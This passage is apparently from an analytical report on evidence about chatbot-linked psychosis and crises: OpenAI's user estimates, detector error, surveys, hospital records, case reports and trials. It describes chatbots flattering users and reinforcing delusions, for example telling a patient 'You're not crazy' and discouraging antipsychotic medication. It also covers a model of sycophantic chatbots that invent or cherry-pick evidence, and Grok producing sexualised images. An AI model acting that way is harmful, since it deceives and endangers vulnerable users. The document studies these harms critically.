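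The three groups overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, which is exactly the sum of the suicidal and attachment groups.

OpenAI's percentage of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its percentage of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. More than 0.15 per cent of users may therefore have expressed suicidal thoughts in some form, but OpenAI did not say how many.

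These are all weekly figures, and they don't convert easily into yearly ones. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If different people did so each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be somewhere in between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many of the people it counted in one week were also counted in the next.

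### How OpenAI found the cases

OpenAI has described its method only in outline. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how ChatGPT should and shouldn't respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. A detection system then flagged real conversations that seemed to fit them.

OpenAI hasn't published the taxonomies, the detector's error rates or the number of conversations behind the estimates. It also hasn't explained whether 0.07 per cent is the share of users the system flagged or a figure corrected for the system's mistakes. *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the members of OpenAI's eight-person advisory council on well-being had not learned how the company reached its psychosis figure. One member, speaking anonymously, wanted more information.

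To its credit, OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis that might change materially, and warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot.

### An invented detector

Suppose that 0.05 per cent of users are true cases. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everybody else. These numbers are invented. In a group of a million users:

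- 500 people are true cases, and the detector flags 450 of them.
- 999,500 people are not, and the detector flags about 500 of them.

Of the 950 or so people flagged, 450 are in crisis, so about 47 per cent of the flags are right. The detector is right about 99.95 per cent of the people who are not in crisis, but they outnumber those in crisis by about 2,000 to one, so even this small error rate produces about 500 false alarms. A company that estimated the share of users in crisis by counting flags would report 0.095 per cent, nearly double the true figure.

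OpenAI makes much the same point in a footnote, where it compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease. But without the two error rates, a reader can't make the correction. The correction is the earlier formula for Adler's classifiers, rearranged, where s is the share of true cases caught and f is the share of other users wrongly flagged:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The table applies this to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, on the assumption that it is the uncorrected share of flagged users. The error rates are again invented.

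| True cases caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Actual number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 622,000 |
| 90% | 0.03% | 356,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 178,000 |
| 50% | None | 1.1 million |

A change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can therefore remove most of the estimated cases. If the detector judges each message separately and a typical user sends 50 a week, a false alarm on one in every 100,000 messages is enough to flag about 0.05 per cent of users wrongly each week.

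OpenAI could correct for false alarms fairly cheaply by having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. A sample would be more practical than a full review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the messages it has to review.

Missed cases are much harder to count. In the invented example, 50 of the roughly 999,000 users the detector didn't flag are missed cases, so a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 20,000 users to find one. The company could concentrate on users with a weaker warning sign, such as very long sessions, but it would still miss people without that sign.

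### Crisis and harm

Even a perfectly accurate detector would count people in crisis whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. The 0.07 per cent would include someone who was psychotic before opening the app, as well as someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a doctor. Futurism overlooked this when it described the figures as perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that unfold after a chatbot has validated a user's delusions.

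Any group of 800 million people will include many who are seriously ill. Roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a group that size would include more than 2.5 million people with the condition. Most of them won't be acutely psychotic in a given week, or won't mention it to ChatGPT, but people with schizophrenia could still account for a large part of OpenAI's figure. Suicidal thoughts are far more common. Platformer cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

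Distress may also lead people to use chatbots. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey in which 49 per cent of chatbot users who reported a mental health condition used chatbots for support with it. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12 per cent of American teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. If ChatGPT's users showed more distress than the general population, the reason could be that distressed people seek out chatbots.

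The background rates don't rule out harm from ChatGPT either. The gap between 0.15 per cent and 12.6 per cent doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because the first figure covers a week and requires signs of planning, while the second covers a year and requires only serious thoughts. People also tell surveys things that they may never type into a chatbot. If ChatGPT had contributed to the crisis of only 1 in 50 of the 560,000, that would still be about 11,000 people.

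A trend would be more informative than an estimate for a single week. If the share of users with signs of mania rose during the few days of OpenAI's unusually flattering update in April 2025 and then fell, that would be some evidence that the model's behaviour mattered, because the background rate of mania is unlikely to have changed so quickly. OpenAI could still check by running its current detector on whatever older conversations it has kept. Steven Adler has criticised the company for not publishing such a trend. Psychiatric records offer another way to look for an effect, and they don't depend on OpenAI's detector.

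### The improvements that OpenAI claimed

The same post gave three kinds of evidence that the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025 had improved ChatGPT's replies.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poor replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor replies to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
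| Acceptable replies to hard cases, as an automatic grader judged them, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The first row concerns real use, so it should matter most, but it gives only relative changes. A 65 per cent fall could mean that poor replies went from 30 per cent to 10.5 or from 3 per cent to about 1, so readers can't work out how many people in crisis still got a poor reply. The detector's mistakes affect this row too. If many flagged conversations were false alarms, part of the improvement concerns people who weren't in crisis.

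ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 per cent of the time. It seems to have taken this figure from the third row, presumably by subtracting the 91 per cent of replies that were acceptable from 100. But OpenAI chose those test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The score also covers everything the company wants from a reply, not just whether it mentions a helpline. The real failure rate could be well below 9 per cent. OpenAI could prevent this misreading by publishing the rate for real conversations.

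The rise from 27 to 92 per cent is probably the least useful figure in the table, though it is the most impressive. OpenAI explains in the addendum to its system card that it built the tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, so an older model was bound to score badly. The company also used the same taxonomies to teach the new model how to respond and to grade its responses. A model can learn to meet one standard without improving as much when judged by another.

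The figures for suicide and self-harm also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The post gives the August model a score of 77 per cent, but the addendum, published the same day, reports that it scored 87.4 and 80.5 per cent on two self-harm tests. No average of those two scores can be as low as 77. The October scores of 93.3 and 89.0 per cent are consistent with the post's 91. The post may have used different conversations or graded them differently. The discrepancy matters because failures fell by about 60 per cent if the August score was 77, but by only about 45 per cent if it was 84, midway between the addendum's two results.

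The clinicians' ratings are a better check because the raters had relevant training. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. They belonged to OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and some members of the group had also written ideal replies for the company. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were undesirable, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, similar to what graders achieved in the studies of delusional conversations.

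The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the other two measures did, but this doesn't mean that the other measures were inflated, because the baselines differed. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other measures were relative to the August version of GPT-5, which may have been worse than GPT-4o. That version did badly in Sam Paech's test that month.

Some outside evidence supports the claim that the update helped. Kirgis and colleagues got the opposite of Paech's result when they repeated the test in October. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT's emotional effects with OpenAI found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. ChatGPT's replies therefore quite likely improved, though outsiders can't confirm by how much.

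### Later figures

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated figures within six months to a year, but the company doesn't appear to have done so. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, announced more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimate of users in crisis. At the October 2025 rates, 900 million users would include 630,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, though nobody outside the company knows whether those rates still hold.

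OpenAI published a report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, on the same day as Common Sense Media's critical assessment. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours straight. The average is reassuring about typical users but not about the few who spend hours on ChatGPT, who feature in most reports of delusional spirals. Coverage of the report includes no estimate of how many teenagers show signs of a crisis.

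*OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped using ChatGPT within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of these teenagers might have stopped in that time anyway. To find out, the company would have to withhold the reminder from a random group of teenagers in equally long sessions and see how many stopped within the same five minutes.

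*Who's in Charge?*, a paper Anthropic published in January 2026, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and reported that this had become more common over time. The results can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because they count conversations rather than users, and concern the chatbot's possible influence rather than the user's state of mind.

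### A survey of blog readers

Outsiders can try to estimate how common these cases are by surveying people, but an ordinary survey doesn't work well for something this rare. If 1 person in 8,000 was affected in a year, a survey asking 4,000 people about themselves would find half a case on average.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, got around this by asking his readers about other people as well. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes the method:

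1. He invited readers to take a survey without telling them the subject, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to respond. He got 4,156 responses.
2. He asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7 per cent said yes, and they reported 77 cases in all.
3. He assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers, which with the 100 friends made 150 people. The respondents therefore covered 4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people.
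4. He divided the 77 cases by that number, which gives about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander also tested the method on two known rates by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey gave 0.3 per cent for twins, against a known rate of 0.4 per cent, and 1.2 per cent for Michaels, against 1.3 per cent.

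This check suggests that 150 is a reasonable guess at how many people respondents had in mind. But respondents may know a friend's name without knowing about the friend's delusions. If they would have heard about a psychotic episode in only 50 of those 150 people, the same 77 cases would mean a rate of about 1 in 2,700. Alexander accepts that the survey covers only cases severe enough for friends to notice.

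With 77 cases, random variation alone would put the rate between about 1 in 6,500 and 1 in 10,000. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem than chance. Alexander's readers are richer, more educated and more interested in AI than average, and he admits he can't tell whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. He found no difference between Americans and others. The respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as AI psychosis, and few were probably qualified to diagnose it.

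Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough for Alexander to classify, and he judged that six of those didn't involve psychosis at all. The other 60 divided as follows:

| The person, according to the respondent | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Had no known risk factor and developed odd ideas, but was otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
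| Had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group fits the popular picture of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. It makes up a tenth of the cases, so Alexander puts the yearly rate for this strict definition at about 1 in 100,000. This estimate is much less certain than the first because it rests on 6 cases out of 60, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent. Alexander also had to assume people had no risk factor when the respondent hadn't mentioned one, so some of the six may have had a history that their friends didn't know about. The other groups still matter, because a chatbot can harm somebody who was already ill.

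OpenAI's figure is much higher, at about 1 in 1,400 users in a week. Both estimates can be roughly right, because OpenAI counts anyone who shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, while Alexander's respondents counted only people whose trouble they connected with a chatbot. If so, most of the people in OpenAI's count have crises that nobody around them would blame on ChatGPT. False alarms at OpenAI and cases hidden from friends would also help explain the gap, and the available data can't separate these explanations.

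Alexander offered his number only as a rough order of magnitude, when he knew of no other attempt, and he published most of the responses so others could check his work. A better survey would put the same questions to a random sample of the public and also ask respondents how many people they know well enough to notice such a change. The other outside numbers are counts. The Observer's investigation found 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm, and the Human Line Project had collected 376 reports of psychiatric emergencies. These counts show that the reports involve more than a handful of people, but they don't give a rate.

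### Images that anyone could count

Outside researchers had a much easier job in January 2026, when users of the social network X were getting xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could collect them without xAI's help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million and estimated that Grok had produced around 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days, but counted only images of women. The sampling error for 20,000 images is less than one percentage point, so most of the difference must come from the period and the definition. Anyone who disagrees with a definition can recount the images using another. Researchers can't do that with private ChatGPT conversations, or with images that people made privately with Grok.

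## Establishing whether the chatbot caused the harm

OpenAI's estimates count users who show signs of a crisis, whatever the cause. Hospital records come closer to showing the cause, because clinicians write down how a patient became ill and sometimes mention a chatbot. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients with mental illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a search of more than ten million Danish psychiatric notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

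### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

The team used the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants.

1. They took every patient with at least one contact between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. This gave 53,974 patients and 10,712,856 notes.
2. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chat-bot" and "Chat GTP". ChatGPT itself had supplied the list of likely misspellings.
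3. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.
4. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these notes separately and looked for signs that chatbot use had potentially contributed to a patient's symptoms. Their examples included a chatbot that stimulates a delusion or becomes the object of one, and a patient with an eating disorder who uses it to focus on calories. They settled disagreements by discussion.

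Of the 38 patients, 11 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. Mania, obsessions, depression and several other categories had fewer than five patients each. The team couldn't describe individual cases because that might identify someone, and Danish law prevents them from sharing the notes, so outsiders can't check their judgements.

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07 per cent, but this Danish figure isn't a rate of harm. Its match with OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania is a coincidence. Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search would miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or "Gemini", so the count of suspected cases is too low. But the readers required only that a chatbot had potentially contributed to harm, so some of the 38 may not have been harmed at all. Saying that chatbots harmed 30 per cent of users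 (38 of 126) would also be wrong, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than one that helps with everyday tasks.

The notes can't establish cause either because, as the team acknowledges, nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. But press coverage of "AI psychosis" can't have prompted many of the notes, since the search period ended before most of it was published.

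Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise in notes about potentially harmful use. The published letter describes the rise for all notes that mention a chatbot, including the harmless ones, and growing use of ChatGPT could explain much of it. Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, told the university that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His warning is sensible as a precaution, but the notes can't establish that risk.

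### A second search with comparison groups

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, up to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and sorted the 73 they found into three groups.

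| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| A delusion involving AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The third group shows how often delusions can involve AI when there is no record that the patient talked to a chatbot. In the first group, raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new ones in only three previously healthy people.

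Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but clinicians seeing a patient in a first episode are also looking for a cause, so they may ask more about recent habits and record more of the answers. Bergson and colleagues also describe their figure of 0.013 per cent as converging with OpenAI's data. OpenAI's figure of 0.01 per cent is similar, but it is a share of messages, while theirs is a share of patients over three years, so theirs can't confirm it.

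### What psychiatrists could check in one chat log

Neither search used chat logs, but Pierre and colleagues had one for *You're Not Crazy* (2025). It came from a 26-year-old medical professional whom they call Ms. A. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she had depression and anxiety, and took a stimulant for attention deficit disorder. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and came to suspect that her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself.

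The log shows that Ms. A then pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to him.

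The psychiatrists could use the chat log to check the chatbot's replies and warnings, the woman's requests, and the order in which her belief developed. The doctors in the bromide case had much less evidence. The psychiatrists conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions, rather than merely being their subject, as a television might be. The log supports this as a description of the conversation, but it can't show whether a sleepless, grieving woman on stimulants would have become psychotic that night anyway. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

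### Rival explanations

Ms. A's case contains most of the rival explanations at once, and other cases show them more separately.

- Prior illness. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her log began three months before she reached hospital, which fits the idea that the chatbot contributed. But she had a family history of mood disorders, and doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can cause manic episodes without any chatbot.
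- Sleep loss. The girl arrived after seven days of total insomnia and recalled talking to the chatbot for five hours at night. Lack of sleep can trigger mania, and mania keeps people awake. A chatbot might also do harm simply by keeping someone up, whatever it writes.
- Drugs. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. ChatGPT told him that he might be "a prototype for what's next", but the doctors consider the drugs the likelier cause.
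- Illness that drives heavy use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis, and had been on medication for weeks, when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

A chatbot may also supply the subject of a delusion without causing the illness. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. Unlike a television, a chatbot answers, so this explanation is weaker for cases like Ms. A's, where the replies developed the belief. It could still explain many of the cases in hospital records.

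These explanations don't exclude one another. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility that illness leads to chatbot use, which then shapes the symptoms. The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

A narrower harm can be easier to trace to a chatbot. Shah and Morrin's patient refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. His transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it. The chatbot may have influenced that refusal even if it had little to do with why he became ill. Investigators might learn more by asking what a chatbot changed at a particular moment than whether it caused a whole illness.

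### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| Evidence | What would point to the chatbot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Heavy use begins before the first symptoms | Early symptoms are easy to miss and may themselves increase use |
| Dose | Risk rises with hours of use or with a more sycophantic model | People who are getting ill may choose to use it more |
| Stopping and restarting | Symptoms fade when use stops and return when it resumes | Treatment, sleep and drug use usually change too |
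| Comparison groups | Patients used chatbots more before they fell ill than similar people who stayed well | Researchers must ask both groups in the same way |

Ms. A's relapse shows the difficulty with the third row. Three months after she left hospital, her delusions returned while she was using ChatGPT heavily again. But her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. The chatbot had also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which counts against it as the main cause. Doctors can't ethically test the chatbot's role by sending a recovered patient back to the old model.

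Comparison groups can mislead too. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed young American adults and screened them for early signs of psychosis. Among those who had used chatbots, 22 per cent of the higher-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the lower-risk group. The odds of such frequent use were therefore about 2.6 times as high:

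(53 / 188) / (60 / 544) = 2.56

The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. If a later study found 2.6 times the odds of frequent chatbot use among patients with new psychosis, the difference could be entirely due to vulnerable people using chatbots more. To rule this out, the researchers would have to match patients with people who had a similar risk before anyone fell ill. They would preferably use dated logs, since patients may misremember when their heavy use began.

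Model updates, such as the one in April 2025 that made OpenAI's chatbot overly flattering, can help researchers separate a chatbot's effects from a user's existing illness, because the illness can't determine when a company changes its chatbot. But hospital records would reveal only a large effect. In a hospital system that normally admits 100 patients with new mania a week, the number can vary from about 80 to 120 by chance, so a real increase of 10 per cent in one week would probably go unnoticed. Researchers would need to pool records from many hospitals to detect an increase that small.

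### The randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI

Random assignment deals with rival explanations best because it spreads prior illness, poor sleep and other differences roughly evenly between the groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed it. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

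The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

Participants became very slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than people who used text. The largest of these differences was 0.11 points, on the five-point scale for dependence. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but slightly less dependence than open-ended ones.

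The most quoted result is that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. However, the researchers set only a minimum for daily use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The survey of psychosis risk has the same weakness. The association was also small, with an increase of one standard deviation in daily use associated with only 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale.

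Although users were randomly assigned to voice or text, the comparison isn't quite clean, because the analysis adjusts for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the version they were assigned. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and engaging-voice users averaged 6.2.

None of this can settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas Allan Brooks averaged more than 14 hours. The sample is also far too small for rare outcomes. If chatbot use led to psychosis in 1 person in 10,000 a year, the expected number of cases in the trial would be

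981 × (1 / 10,000) × (4 / 52) = 0.0075

A four-week trial like this would almost certainly see no cases of psychosis even if the danger were real. If none of 981 people became psychotic, the risk over four weeks could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would be catastrophic among hundreds of millions of users. The trial could also miss cases, because more than 60 per cent of those enrolled didn't finish and anyone who became seriously ill would probably drop out.

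Making the trial bigger isn't practical. If psychosis affected 1 person in 10,000 a year without chatbots and 2 in 10,000 with them, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial among patients recovering from psychosis could be much smaller. Shah and Morrin's patient had a care plan that restricted his use of chatbots, and hospitals could offer such plans to randomly chosen patients. If the plans cut the share of patients who relapse within a year from 30 to 20 per cent, about 290 patients in each group would be enough. These relapse rates are made up to illustrate why it makes sense to study people at high risk.

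A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial, which followed 183 people for 21 days, found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness or human relationships. With roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

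### How a chatbot could mislead an ideal reasoner

One might suppose that only people who are ill or reason badly could enter a delusional spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, test this idea with a mathematical model. A Bayesian reasoner is one who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the model, such a user wonders which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at 50 per cent for each, and the true answer is "safe". Each round of conversation has four steps:

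1. The user expresses an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure of a claim, she has a 70 per cent chance of voicing it.
2. The chatbot gathers two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
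4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of the claim it supports. Twelve more reports for "dangerous" than for "safe" take her odds from 1 to 1.5¹², or about 130, so she is more than 99 per cent sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. It happens in at most (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or about 0.8 per cent, of conversations with an honest chatbot, and in half of those with a completely sycophantic one. With the sycophantic chatbot, an early run of support for the false claim makes her voice it more often, which brings more support.

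Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the honest chatbot. They then tried two remedies.

The first remedy, forbidding the chatbot to invent anything, helped but didn't solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. At least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the false claim 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices that claim to a fully sycophantic chatbot will hear true but misleading evidence in most rounds.

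The second intervention made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she estimated π, the share of sycophantic replies, as she went along. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 10 and 50 per cent. Above that, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot.

The first version of the user in Chandra and colleagues' paper is not quite the "ideal" reasoner of the title, because she reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about her source. The informed user is a fairer test, and her risk must be small if her assumptions about the chatbot are right. Probability theory then limits her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false claim to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. As Chandra and colleagues point out, a small increase in risk could still affect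 many people when a billion use chatbots.

The model allows a comparison in which only the sycophancy changes, which no case report can provide. It shows that sycophancy is enough to produce confident false beliefs in someone who is healthy, well rested and not taking drugs. It doesn't establish that this happened to Ms. A or Brooks. The simulated user's only source is the chatbot, whereas Brooks gave up his false beliefs partly because he asked Gemini. The model also covers only false beliefs, not other symptoms of psychosis such as Ms. A's agitation and disorganisation.

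An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that something similar happens to real people on a small scale. The 557 participants tried to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even. After three rounds with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent of those who gave a final answer had found it, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The experiment supports the first step of the model, although a wrong guess in a five-minute number game is very different from a delusion.

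### People whom chatbots help

The Danish notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 got help with practical tasks. These numbers can't be compared with the 38, because staff didn't record benefits systematically either, and one evening's relief from loneliness isn't equivalent to a psychotic episode.

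There is some evidence that chatbots can help people in a crisis. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes companion chatbots as a possible lifeline for students in acute distress, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 young doctors and psychologists played patients in crisis and generally rated ChatGPT above 8 out of 10, but found its replies less appropriate for psychosis. They weren't in crisis themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence that it would help someone who was. Buck and Maheux also mention evidence that chatbot-based treatments do better than a waiting list, though a treatment built for patients may have little in common with ChatGPT.

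Comfort and harm can also come from the same conversations. Aquilina's patient called her chatbot "a replacement friend". If researchers had asked her after a month whether it helped with her loneliness, she might well have said yes.

To weigh benefit against harm, researchers would have to measure both in the same group of users over the same period, and compare the results with what those people would otherwise have done. Suppose that in a month a chatbot talks 1,000 people out of a crisis and pushes 100 into one. If 900 of the 1,000 would otherwise have phoned a friend or a helpline that worked just as well, the chatbot prevented only 100 crises, as many as it caused.

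Instead of withdrawing its chatbot, a company could also make it less sycophantic while keeping much of what users find helpful. A trial could randomly assign consenting distressed users to the current version or a less sycophantic one, with clinicians on call, and count how many found help and how many got worse.

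## Former safety staff as public critics

Outsiders depend mostly on people who have worked at OpenAI to learn whether the company knew about the danger and released a flattering version of ChatGPT anyway. Chat logs and hospital notes can't show this, and neither could a trial of a less sycophantic ChatGPT, which would measure how that version affects users now.

### Steven Adler's essay

Adler, the former safety researcher who analysed Allan Brooks's chat log, published an essay in The New York Times in October 2025, which DT Next also ran as *Moral hazard*. Adler had serious doubts about Sam Altman's earlier announcement, on 14 October, that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems of ChatGPT users and would allow erotic content for verified adults.

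Adler starts with an episode from spring 2021, when he led OpenAI's product safety team. A customer was running a text-based role-playing game on OpenAI's technology, and the stories often turned into sexual fantasies, some of them involving children or violent abductions. Players started some of these fantasies and the AI started others. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses. Adler writes that the erotica mattered less than users' intense attachment to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI had no tools to manage that safely.

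Adler argues that Altman gave little evidence that the mental health risks had gone. OpenAI had released and withdrawn an update that reinforced users' delusions, and it later admitted that it hadn't tested for sycophancy. The week Adler's essay appeared, the company published estimates of how many users were in crisis. Adler calls this a small step, because the company left out the earlier figures that would show whether anything had improved. He wants regular public reports on these risks, perhaps every quarter, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way.

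### What he saw for himself

Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). The flattering update, Brooks's spiral and the October fix all came in 2025, so he argues about them as an informed outsider, relying on chat logs, interviews and public documents much as a journalist would.

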